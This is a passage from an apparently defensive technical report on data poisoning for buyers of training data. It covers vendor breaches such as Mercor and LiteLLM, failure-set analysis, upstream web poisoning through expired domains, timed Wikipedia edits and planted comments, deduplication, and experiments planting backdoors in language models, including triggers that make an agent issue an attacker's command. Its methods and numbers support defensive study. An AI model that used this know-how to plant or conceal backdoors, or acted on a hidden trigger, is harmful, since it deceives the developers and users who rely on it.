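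Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. Still, the damage to its business seems to have been limited. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers and reported that Mercor was discussing a valuation twice what it had been the previous October.

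These reports all describe stolen data, and none describes anyone altering training data. The theft could still have made alteration possible, because a stolen cloud key may let its holder write files as well as read them, and SecurityWeek lists malicious code changes among the possible uses of the credentials. The danger also outlasts the 40 minutes. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that nearly five months later, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont found that some of the stolen keys still worked, even though the organisation concerned insisted it had replaced them. An attacker could therefore use credentials stolen in one day to corrupt several vendors months apart, and the incidents would look unrelated.

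Mercor's breach also differs from the case in which the theorems fail, where many vendors of the same buyer are compromised together. It involved one vendor that served many laboratories, and the reports identify no second data vendor that lost data through LiteLLM. For a laboratory with 20 vendors, a compromise of Mercor alone would raise ε by 0.05, which the theorems can tolerate.

The malware in LiteLLM could, however, have compromised several of a buyer's vendors at once. If data vendors used LiteLLM at the estimated rate of 36 percent, about seven of a buyer's 20 vendors would have had it. Fewer would have been infected, because LiteLLM was safe for anyone who had stayed on an older version, used its hosted service or ran its official packaged image. Companies that share a tool therefore do not always fail together, even when an attacker takes over the tool.

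Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces a second attack, in October, to a master key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May. The company removed the file but did not cancel the key. An attacker used the key to release another malicious version, which users downloaded about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote. Two compromises in seven months suggest that 1 percent is not too high an estimate of the chance that someone tampers with a popular tool. The chance that such tampering leads to twelve corrupted deliveries is smaller, and nobody has measured it.

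### Other common causes

File-transfer software is an obvious candidate, since vendors have to send their data somehow. In 2023, the Cl0p ransomware gang exploited a flaw in one such program, MOVEit, to break into hundreds of organisations. Nolan puts the number of people affected at nearly 100 million. That campaign also aimed at theft and extortion.

Shared cloud credentials have led to tampering in at least one case. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, discovered in October 2026 that someone had used its internal credentials without permission. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes how Uber, Cursor and Notion each traced an incident to that breach. Uber lost driver's licence data, and Notion found chat transcripts among the exposed material. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key that opened a store of records from coding agents. Credentials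 in those records gave access to Cursor's extension marketplace, where a tampered extension ended up. None of the three firms was acting as a data vendor, but a thief who found a vendor's storage keys could similarly go from reading files to changing them.

Companies can fail together without sharing a supplier if they make the same mistake. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026) reports that the security firm Wiz tested 3,074 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet and found that 294 accepted the example administrator key, "sk-1234". An attacker who tried that key on every gateway would get into all 294 with the same few lines of code.

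There is less evidence of compromise through shared workers or shared annotation software. People who trade in worker accounts offer accounts on several platforms, so one group could write items for several vendors. Annotation software that several vendors use could alter labels at all of them. Both are plausible, but there seems to be no public case of either corrupting several vendors' data. Vendors may also resell the same upstream data, in which case corruption in that data could reach all of them without anyone breaking into their systems.

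### From a count to a list of failure sets

A single number ε describes such risks badly. One group of twelve vendors may have a 1 percent chance of failing together, while another group of twelve almost never would. A limit of nine failures rules out both cases. Raising it to twelve allows both, but the theorems then guarantee nothing.

Cryptographers faced this problem in secure multi-party computation, where several parties compute a result together without showing one another their inputs. *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation* (Hirt and Maurer, 2000) replaced the limit on the number of cheaters with an adversary structure, which Fitzi et al. define as the collection of all sets of players that can cheat together without breaking the protocol's security. *MPC vs. SFE* gives one reason to prefer an adversary structure, which is that some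 coalitions may be more likely than others.

A data buyer can do the same by listing failure sets. Each is a set of vendors that could all be hostile at once, such as those that use the same tool. The buyer assumes that all the vendors who are actually hostile belong to a single set on the list. They may be only part of that set, so a tool's failure set also covers the case in which only some of its users were compromised.

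The condition that replaces "fewer than half" is that no two sets on the list may together cover all the vendors. To see why, suppose that two sets, S and T, do cover them all. Every vendor in S delivers items from one distribution, and every other vendor delivers items from a different one. There are two ways to explain this:

- The vendors in S are hostile, and the rest are honest.
- The vendors in S are honest, and the rest are hostile. This is also allowed, because everyone outside S belongs to T.

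Both explanations fit the same data, so the buyer cannot tell which distribution is the target. If the two distributions do not overlap, any estimate will be at least 0.5 away from one of them in total variation distance, however much data each vendor delivers.

If no two sets cover all the vendors, the buyer can find usable data with a simple search, provided that honest vendors share the target distribution:

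1. Pick a set from the list and put its vendors aside.
2. Check whether the remaining vendors all agree with one another, using the same thresholds as the discrepancy filter.
3. If they agree, train on their data. If not, try the next set.

The search succeeds with high probability, because the set that contains the hostile vendors will pass if it is tested. A different set may pass first, but this does little harm. The two sets together do not cover every vendor, so at least one honest vendor lies outside both. The other vendors the buyer kept all agree with that one, which limits the harm they can do, as in the discrepancy filter. The excess risk is of order 1/√n and vanishes as deliveries grow. The buyer does about as well as it would with a single vendor it knew to be honest, without having to know which vendor is honest.

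The old majority rule is a special case. Assuming that at most nine of 20 vendors are hostile is the same as listing all 167,960 sets of nine vendors as possible hostile groups. Any two of these sets cover at most 18 vendors, so the condition holds. It fails for sets of ten, because two of them can cover all 20.

Hirt and Maurer proved that secure computation is possible against passive cheaters, who only pool what they learn, if and only if no two of the sets of players that might be corrupted together cover all the players. Against active cheaters, who may send anything, the condition is that no three of these sets cover all the players. Hostile vendors are active, but the buyer needs only the two-set condition because it receives every delivery itself and vendors have no secrets to keep from it. The idea of listing the possible corrupted sets can therefore be taken from cryptography, but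 learning from data needs a separate argument.

The same condition appears in the design of replicated databases, which keep copies on several machines. A quorum is a group of machines that can act for the whole system. *Quorum Systems* explains that the good coalitions are the complements of the bad ones, and that any two quorums must share at least one party. If two failure sets together include every machine, the groups left after removing each one share no members, so nothing ensures that their records agree. Malkhi and Reiter used quorums with larger overlaps to protect a replicated database against machines that give false answers.

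### Six vendors and two shared tools

Suppose a buyer has six vendors, A to F. Vendors A, B, C and D use tool X, and D and E use tool Y. F uses neither, but it might be compromised in some other way. The buyer's list has three sets: {A, B, C, D}, {D, E} and {F}. The condition holds because the first two sets together leave out F, the first and third leave out E, and the last two leave out A, B and C.

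One month, A to D deliver matching data, E and F also match each other, and the two groups disagree. The buyer goes through the list:

| Set put aside | Vendors left | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | E, F | Yes |
| D, E | A, B, C, F | No, F differs from the rest |
| F | A, B, C, D, E | No, E differs from the rest |

Only the first explanation works, so the buyer trusts two vendors over four. A majority vote would have picked the other side.

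If F now installs tool Y, the second failure set becomes {D, E, F}, which together with {A, B, C, D} covers every vendor. If the same data arrives again, the buyer can't tell whether tool X or tool Y failed. F's choice of software has removed the guarantee, even though every vendor is as careful as before.

A list also has to be long enough. In the version where F does not use Y, suppose that each vendor fails by itself with probability 5 percent and each tool fails with probability 1 percent, causing all its users to fail. The chance that none of the three sets contains all the hostile vendors is then 2.1 percent. Assuming that at most two vendors are hostile would be wrong less often, 1.4 percent of the time, because the short list leaves out most pairs of unrelated failures. The buyer can reduce the list's risk to 0.7 percent by adding every pair made up of one vendor from A to D and either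 E or F, which does not violate the condition. The buyer cannot add {E, F}, because that pair and tool X's users together include every vendor. It also cannot allow for tool X and E failing at the same time, because {A, B, C, D, E} and {F} together include every vendor.

### What the buyer has to find out

To write such a list, the buyer needs to know which software each vendor runs, who else holds keys to its storage, and which contractors work for several vendors. Vendors may be unable to provide this information. LiteLLM warned that other packages could have installed the malicious versions as a dependency, so a company could have been exposed without choosing LiteLLM. A hostile vendor could also lie. If the buyer misses a link, the list will be too short, and the buyer may lose its guarantee without any sign of this in the data.

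Tools also have their own suppliers. TeamPCP got into LiteLLM through the scanner Trivy, which a vendor listing its AI software would have had little reason to mention. If the makers of tools X and Y both relied on one scanner, then A, B, C, D and E could all fail together, and the buyer would have a guarantee only if it assumed that F is always honest.

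## When vendors share upstream data

Vendors with no software in common can still deliver the same bad items if they all got them from the same upstream origin, such as a website, a public dataset or a chatbot whose answers annotators copy. Inspecting the vendors' own security would not reveal that someone had corrupted the origin.

### From one web page to a training set

Corruption can travel from an origin to a buyer in four steps:

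1. An attacker plants false text on a web page.
2. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, stores the altered page in a public archive.
3. Several vendors take pages from the archive. Each runs its own filters, and some add labels or write questions about the text.
4. The buyer receives the false text from several vendors, each time under a different source label.

Each of these vendors has the same bad items, which make up a small fraction α of its data. A source slack of η = α covers this case, but it becomes normal for every vendor's defects to skew the data in the same direction, which is the worst case for that slack. The vendors that use the archive also form a failure set, which the buyer can list only if it knows where their data came from.

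### Expired domains and timed edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheaply an outsider could corrupt upstream data. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images themselves. If the owner of a listed domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and serve different images to later downloaders.

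The researchers looked up every domain in ten such datasets and priced the expired ones. For $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01 percent of the images in each dataset, which is about 41,000 of the 408 million images listed in LAION-400M. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1 percent of it on the day it was released.

To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent of the total. The resulting model misclassified a chosen image as intended in 60 percent of trials.

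They also found that the largest lists supply smaller ones. Two other datasets, PMD and LAION-Aesthetics, consist almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en. A buyer who treated those two as separate sources could receive the same attacker's images from both.

Their second attack targets Wikipedia. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but training sets use snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, taken twice a month. The snapshot program read the articles in a fixed order, so the researchers could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach a given article. A false edit made just before that moment stays in the snapshot even if an editor removes it soon after. The researchers estimated from past edit records that an attacker could get false edits to 6.5 percent of English articles into a snapshot. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2 percent. These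 estimates ignore rate limits and bans, which would lower them.

Six of the image datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, which are fingerprints that change if an image changes at all. A downloader that discards every mismatch blocks the domain attack completely but loses a lot of good data. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those still matched their hashes. Three datasets that came out after the paper first appeared had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed reading articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted moderators correct it. With a one-day delay, editors would catch about 90 percent of the edits they eventually revert, compared with 50 percent after five minutes.

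Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the domain attack on the two datasets they checked.

### False claims in public comments

Wikipedia is a small target today. It supplies only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open pretraining dataset, so false edits to 6.5 percent of its articles would affect about 0.004 percent of them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a route with a wider reach, the comment sections of ordinary websites. Their estimate multiplies three shares:

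- 3.4 percent of 181,857 sampled web pages had comments.
- 71.9 percent of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text.
- 5.5 percent of the pages with surviving comments passed Dolma 3's filters.

The product is 0.13 percent. To get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset, roughly the number that planted a backdoor in earlier pretraining experiments, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages. Only about 6,300 of those would have comments. Fewer than a quarter of pages with comments let visitors post without an account, so an attacker who avoided creating accounts would have to search about 800,000 pages. Automated posting tools could handle either number. Graf and colleagues simulated the attack without posting on real websites, so they did not measure how many comments spam filters would block.

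The sampled pages came from Common Crawl, a free archive of crawled web pages. Common Crawl supplies 97 percent of Dolma 3's documents and all of two other large datasets, DCLM and FineWeb, so a single comment on a crawled page can end up in all three.

Corrupted text that reaches the dataset may still have little influence on the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained small models on data in which 0.1 percent of the text favoured one brand over a rival. The largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred that brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Further training on clean conversations reduced the difference to under 3 points.

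### How much public datasets share

Public pretraining data usually starts from Common Crawl, as *GneissWeb* (2025) notes. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) measured the resulting overlap by merging seven Arabic datasets. The merged data held 301 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read), and removing near-duplicates cut this by 41 percent. The same procedure removed 45 percent of their Turkish data.

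The text two datasets share can be a large part of one and a small part of the other. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, found that 58 percent of the Tamil text in the dataset C4 also appears in CulturaX, but only 7 percent of CulturaX's appears in C4. A poisoned Tamil page from C4 would therefore be quite likely to appear in CulturaX, while most of CulturaX's Tamil pages could not have come from C4.

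Some datasets overlap very little with others. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic web pages and PDFs, 88 percent of documents had no likely match in three reference datasets. But little overlap doesn't prove a separate origin. Nearly 94 percent of the documents in ArabicWeb24 survived Alrashed and Orabona's duplicate removal because its makers had kept pages that the other datasets dropped, yet it comes from Common Crawl as they do. Someone who tampered with Common Crawl could still reach ArabicWeb24 and those other datasets.

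Post-training datasets borrow directly from one another. *OpenDataArena* (2025) reports that most new open datasets rework existing ones and that data made from scratch is scarce. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents read the documentation of 83 popular datasets, find the sources it named, and repeat the process for those sources. The search led to 430 datasets with 971 links between them. One set of maths problems fed directly into 19 other datasets.

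Li and colleagues also traced how unwanted items spread along these links. Omni-Math is a set of olympiad problems for testing models, so training data should not include it. The makers of the Caco-1.3M dataset did not add it, but 38 percent of Omni-Math's problems got in through other datasets they had used. This was not an attack, but poisoned items could spread in the same way.

These measurements cover public datasets, and comparable figures for commercial vendors do not seem to exist. Vendors that repackage web data may overlap as much as the public datasets do, while those that write new items to order may overlap much less.

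### The same chatbot behind different annotators

New items can also share an origin if the people who write them use the same language model. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Forty-four of those 100 had seen signs of language-model use, and 14 of the 44 had noticed very similar answers from several workers. The paper also cites an earlier study in which 34 percent of participants on the platform Prolific admitted to using language models for open-ended questions.

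The survey is indirect evidence about data vendors because it covers crowd platforms and does not identify the models that workers used. Among vendors, the clearest case is Scale AI's project for Google, where contributors submitted reasoning generated by GPT models. If contractors elsewhere do the same, a popular model's consistent mistakes could appear in data from several vendors that have never dealt with one another. An attacker who had corrupted that model could also affect the data from all of those vendors.

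### When agreement misleads the filter

Agreement between vendors is good evidence only if they got their information separately. Suppose each of five vendors has a 2 percent chance of getting a fact wrong. If they researched it independently, the chance that all five are wrong is about 3 in a billion. If they all copied it from one website that has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all five are wrong is still 2 percent.

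The discrepancy filter of Konstantinov and colleagues accepts a source that agrees with at least half of the others, so it can make errors when sources share an origin. Suppose ten vendors deliver 40,000 labelled items each. Six of them took the same 800 mislabelled items from one origin, so 2 percent of each vendor's delivery is poisoned. The other four vendors' deliveries are clean.

A rule that labels everything correctly has an average loss of 0 on a clean vendor and 0.02 on a poisoned one, so the discrepancy between them is about 0.02. If the sampling error is 1/√n, the filter's threshold is 2/√40,000 = 0.01, so the two kinds of vendor disagree. The filter accepts each poisoned vendor because it agrees with five of the nine others, and rejects each clean vendor because it agrees with only three.

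Before filtering, 4,800 of the 400,000 items were poisoned, or 1.2 percent. The filter removed 160,000 correct items and none of the poisoned ones, so 4,800 of the remaining 240,000 are poisoned, or 2 percent.

The outcome depends on how many vendors used the bad origin:

| Poisoned vendors | Vendors the filter keeps | Poison before | Poison after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The six clean ones | 0.8% | 0% |
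| 5 | None | 1.0% | No data left |
| 6 | The six poisoned ones | 1.2% | 2% |
| 10 | All ten | 2% | 2% |

With five poisoned vendors, every vendor agrees with only four of the nine others, which is less than half. With six, a majority of sources are corrupted, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

Larger deliveries protect the buyer from a hostile minority, but here they cause the failure. With only 2,500 items per vendor, the threshold would be 0.04, so all ten vendors would pass and the poison would stay at 1.2 percent. Widening the threshold by 2η, with η = 0.02, has the same effect.

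Alrashed and Orabona select data by agreement, keeping only documents that appear in at least two datasets. They treat each dataset's filters as an independent check on quality. A model trained on the selected Arabic documents scored 0.161 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 0.154 for the best single dataset.

However, those votes are weak evidence that a page is honest. Most of the datasets drew on the same archive, so a false claim in fluent prose could pass several filters and collect several votes. Some votes are also not independent, since the largest overlap in the Arabic data is between C4 and CulturaX, which draws partly on the multilingual version of C4.

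Carlini and colleagues suggest counting websites instead, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many of them. An attacker would then have to alter many sites, which is harder than altering one page that many datasets copy. The attack is still possible where sites accept automated comments.

### Removing duplicates

A buyer can limit an origin's influence by keeping one copy of each item. Exact copies are easy to find. For near-copies, Alrashed and Orabona use a common method called MinHash:

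1. Split each document into overlapping strings of five characters. The similarity J of two documents is the number of distinct strings they share, divided by the number that appear in either.
2. Apply 112 random numbering schemes to the strings, and record the lowest number that each scheme gives in each document. For any one scheme, two documents have the same lowest number with probability J.
3. Divide the 112 numbers into 14 groups of eight, and compare two documents only if they match on a whole group.
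4. Put documents with an estimated similarity of at least 0.8 into one cluster, and keep one document per cluster.

The chance that the method compares two documents is

1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴,

which is 92 percent at J = 0.8 but only 5 percent at J = 0.5. It can thus search enormous collections without comparing every pair. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a three-stage clean-up, with MinHash as the second stage, that cut a web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion.

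In the ten-vendor example, removing duplicates across vendors leaves one copy of each of the 800 poisoned items, or 0.2 percent of the data. If the buyer credits each surviving copy to the first vendor on its list, one vendor has all the poison and the other nine are clean. The discrepancy filter then rejects that vendor, and no poison remains. If the buyer filters before removing duplicates, it loses the clean vendors.

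Removing duplicates works so well here because the six vendors have only their poisoned items in common. If all ten had resold the same delivery, removing duplicates would shrink the good and bad data by the same proportion, and the poison would stay at 2 percent.

Paraphrasing defeats the method more often. Graf and colleagues had a language model paraphrase poisoned web pages paragraph by paragraph, as some developers do to improve web text. The false claims survived in 65 percent of the documents, although a paraphrase may share few five-character strings with the original. Paraphrasing helps against some backdoors, since a nonsense trigger word survived in only 7 percent of documents.

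Another weakness is that an attacker can put the same comment on pages that otherwise differ. In Graf and colleagues' tests, removing whole-document duplicates did not change how many planted comments survived. Comparing individual sentences, as the makers of Agaram 2.5B did, would catch a repeated comment, but a language model can easily write thousands of versions of one claim.

Re-annotation causes a similar problem. If six vendors take the same questions from one origin and write their own answers, a search for identical question-answer pairs finds nothing. Matching on the questions alone would find the overlap, but keeping only one answer per question would discard honest answers from the other vendors.

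Developers also have reasons not to remove every copy. FineWeb's developers removed near-duplicates only within each Common Crawl snapshot, so copies from different months can remain. According to *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), tests by FineWeb's developers had shown that aggressively removing duplicates across all snapshots could make the dataset worse.

### Grouping items by origin

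The buyer could instead treat all data from one origin as one source, regardless of which vendor sold it. In the ten-vendor example, the 800 poisoned items would form a single bad source. The whole-source corruption assumption then fits well again, as long as most origins are honest.

Comparing web addresses is an easy first check for shared data. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) compared older and newer versions of seven South Slavic web collections. The share of addresses that two versions had in common had a correlation of 0.91 with the share of texts they had in common. Seven pairs of related collections are a small sample, and the paper presents the relationship only as a rough guide.

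Comparing copies downloaded from the same address can also expose an expired-domain attack. If one vendor downloaded an image before the domain changed hands and another downloaded it afterwards, their copies will differ. Most differences will be harmless, though, since more than half of the surviving images in Carlini and colleagues' comparison had changed since the original download.

When a dataset no longer carries addresses, the buyer can trace its sources through its documentation, as Li and colleagues did. Documentation can still link a dataset to its origin after someone has reworded every item, when text matching cannot. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot recover sources that a dataset's makers left out or deliberately hid, and a hostile vendor has good reason to hide them.

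The buyer must also decide what counts as one origin. If Common Crawl is a single origin, 97 percent of Dolma 3's documents fall into one group, leaving almost nothing to compare it with. If every website is an origin, an attacker who posts comments on thousands of sites corrupts a small part of each, which is the scattered case that the whole-source theorems handle badly. Many of those sites also run the same software. WordPress accounts for 85 percent of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues found.

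### Detecting copying from shared errors

When vendors conceal their sources, shared mistakes may still reveal that they use the same upstream data. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava proposed this approach for databases in 2009. Two careful, independent sources will agree on most true answers, but they are unlikely to make the same mistakes by chance.

Suppose two vendors answer the same 10,000 questions, each gets 2 percent wrong, and every question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If the vendors work independently, they should give the same wrong answer to about 0.4 questions on average. If one of them copies a fifth of its answers from the other, that number rises to about 40. The number of shared correct answers rises only from 9,604 to 9,643. A buyer who finds 40 shared errors can be confident that the vendors are not independent, and can count their agreement as one vote instead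 of two.

Two vendors may share errors because one copied the other or because both used the same website or chatbot. The errors alone don't show which happened, or who copied whom, but this hardly matters to the buyer because the vendors' agreement is weak evidence either way. A badly worded question can also lead honest annotators to the same mistake, so a few shared errors are weak evidence that the vendors share a source.

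The method requires vendors to answer the same questions, which they rarely do unless the buyer arranges it. A buyer could send every vendor the same few hundred questions, but this would miss vendors that share upstream data only on other topics. Free-text answers are also harder to compare, because the same mistake can appear in different words.

The buyer also needs to know which answers are wrong. Suppose the ten vendors in the earlier example all labelled the same items, and on 800 items the four honest vendors give one label and the other six give another. A buyer who takes the majority label as correct would conclude that the four honest vendors share 800 errors, and would suspect them of copying. The buyer can find the disputed items by comparing the vendors' labels, and checking a few dozen of them by hand would correct the mistake.

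An attacker can do damage with correctly labelled items by choosing which ones to supply. Vendors that pass these items on will share only correct answers, so there will be no shared errors to check.

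## Rare triggers: attacks that succeed while the guarantee holds

All the guarantees so far limit average harm. They bound either the total variation distance between the buyer's estimate and the target distribution or the average risk of a trained rule. An attacker who wants a model to misbehave on only a handful of prompts can stay within such a bound because those prompts contribute little to the average.

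### What an average leaves out

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 0.1 percent of inputs. If some group makes up a fraction p of all inputs, the error rate inside that group can be as high as 0.001/p, because all the mistakes may fall there.

| Group's share of all inputs | Highest possible error rate in the group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% or less | 100% |

A backdoor trigger, such as a string of words that nobody would type by chance, belongs in the last row.

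Total variation distance has the same weakness. Suppose a vendor delivers 10 million documents and 250 of them are bad, so α = 0.000025. With a source slack η of the same size, the vendor counts as honest and the bound holds exactly. Suppose also that all 250 bad documents contain a trigger followed by gibberish, while only one honest document in a billion contains the trigger. The delivery then has, on average, 0.01 honest documents with the trigger. A model that learned this distribution perfectly would be almost flawless on ordinary text, but it would write gibberish after the trigger more than 99.99 percent of the time. The trigger has to be rare for this to work. If one honest document in a thousand contained it, gibberish would follow it only 2.4 percent of the time.

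The discrepancy filter of Konstantinov and colleagues would accept this vendor. The bad documents change any average loss by at most 0.000025, while the filter's threshold, again taken as 2/√n, is about 0.0006 for 10 million documents. Larger deliveries tighten the bound on average harm, but the number of bad documents a vendor can hide below the threshold grows as roughly 2√n, from 200 in a delivery of 10,000 to about 6,300 in a delivery of 10 million.

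A single poisoned item can be enough to plant a backdoor in a simple model. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves this for linear classifiers, among others. A linear classifier scores an input by a weighted sum of its features. Suppose one feature is zero in all honest data, like a pixel that is always black. A poisoned item with a large value there gives the feature a weight. Honest inputs still have a zero there, so the poisoned classifier treats them exactly as a clean one would and has the same average risk. The attacker can then change the classifier's answer by setting the feature to a large value. Peinemann and colleagues do not study whether a check for outliers would catch the poisoned item.

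*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) derives separate risk bounds for clean inputs and for inputs with a trigger. For triggers of a given size, the most effective direction is the one in which the density of clean data falls fastest. The paper also finds that a small fraction of poisoned data produces a weak backdoor. That would be reassuring for a buyer with a lot of clean data, but experiments on language models are less reassuring.

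### The 250-document experiments

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

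The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise. To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 test texts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably degraded.

The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the largest one, so the result barely changed while the share fell by a factor of more than 20.

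A second backdoor made a model switch from English to German. The researchers resumed training Pythia, an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1 to 5 percent. They measured how often the model switched language after the trigger, and checked that it stayed in English without the trigger or after a similar-looking string. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed somewhat more of them when they were concentrated in the same batches, the groups of examples a model processes between updates.

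The fine-tuning experiments are closer to what a buyer of annotated data faces. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. GPT-3.5-turbo showed the same pattern. For its language-switching backdoor, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80 percent, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had a much larger effect, moving the number needed from 20 to 90 in a dataset of 1,000.

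Souly and colleagues say that they explored a narrow set of backdoors and that more complex behaviour may need more poison. They also did not test whether backdoors persist through realistic post-training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model they tested was much smaller than frontier models, and that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data.

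Further clean training weakened the backdoors in several tests. The language switch faded slowly as Pythia's pretraining continued on clean data. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples brought the success rate close to zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the language switch's success rate to below 30 percent, and similar training almost eliminated it in Pythia. But these examples directly opposed the unwanted behaviour, and a buyer who doesn't know what a backdoor does may not have suitable ones.

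### Later results on the number needed

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder behaviour and a fuller training process. They poisoned only the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then turned the models into command-line agents through three stages of clean post-training. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue an attacker's command.

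The backdoor survived. With 0.1 percent of the pretraining data poisoned and a trigger that can occur naturally in some users' work, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of test prompts, and the smallest did so on 13.1 percent. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model did so on only 10.5 percent.

But 0.1 percent of this training set is about 500,000 documents. With only 2,500 poisoned documents using the rare string, the largest model issued the command on 1.4 percent of prompts, compared with 20 percent in the matching run with the full amount of poison. These figures come from single training runs, but they suggest that a complex behaviour needs far more than 250 documents to work reliably.

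Results conflict on how model size affects vulnerability to poisoning. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, larger models were more vulnerable. When Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect after clean instruction tuning, and the two largest kept less than 15 percent. Their poison had no hidden trigger, so ordinary conversations may have weakened the preference more easily. The experiments differ in too many other ways to settle how persistence changes with size.

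Adding clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the same model had written these lists in response to prompts containing the name Michael, under an instruction to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that the copy had written for other prompts without the instruction. With the larger dataset, the model answered in German for 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

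Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone do not show whether German goes with the task or with the name. Clean examples of the same task without the name resolve this. In their simplified model, the strength of the backdoor, as a fraction of the full behaviour, is

1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, and a and c are constants. With the values they chose for illustration (a = 50 and c = 1,500) and q = 1, adding 100,000 clean examples to 5,000 poisoned ones raises the strength from 0.03 to 0.76. No amount of clean data can raise it above 1/(1 + c/n_p), so the attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. In the experiment this was about 500.

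A buyer might test each vendor's delivery by training a trial model on it alone. If Clarke and colleagues are right, that model could look harmless, and the buyer could then create the backdoor by adding honest vendors' data. Their evidence comes mainly from two small language models, and the effect was strongest when the clean data closely matched the poisoned data.

A constant count is not a universal rule either. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work on preference data (people's choices between a model's answers) in which poisoning less than about 5 percent of the data failed to plant a backdoor that worked for all requests.

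### Errors on one chosen example

Some attacks need no trigger. In targeted poisoning, the attacker picks one input in advance, such as a particular photograph, and alters training data so that the model misclassifies it. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that this leaves no trace in the overall distribution. In their experiments, the poisoned images kept their correct labels, and the changes were too small for people to see. A successful attack changes the model's answer to a single image, which lowers its accuracy on a test set of 10,000 by 0.01 percentage points.

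The attacker in these experiments could alter 1 percent of 50,000 training images. The researchers ran 900 attacks, one for each combination of 100 airplane pictures and nine wrong classes. The average success rate was 79 percent, but about 59 percent of the attacks worked in all eight trials, and 17 percent worked in less than 40 percent of their trials.

Xu and colleagues predicted which images were vulnerable by training clean models from 100 random starting points and scoring each image by how often the models classified it correctly during training. Attacks succeeded 47 percent of the time on the plane images with the highest scores and 94 percent of the time on those with the lowest. In another test, attacks on high-scoring images succeeded 73 percent of the time with 5 percent of the data poisoned, while attacks on low-scoring images succeeded 70 percent of the time with only 0.1 percent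 poisoned.

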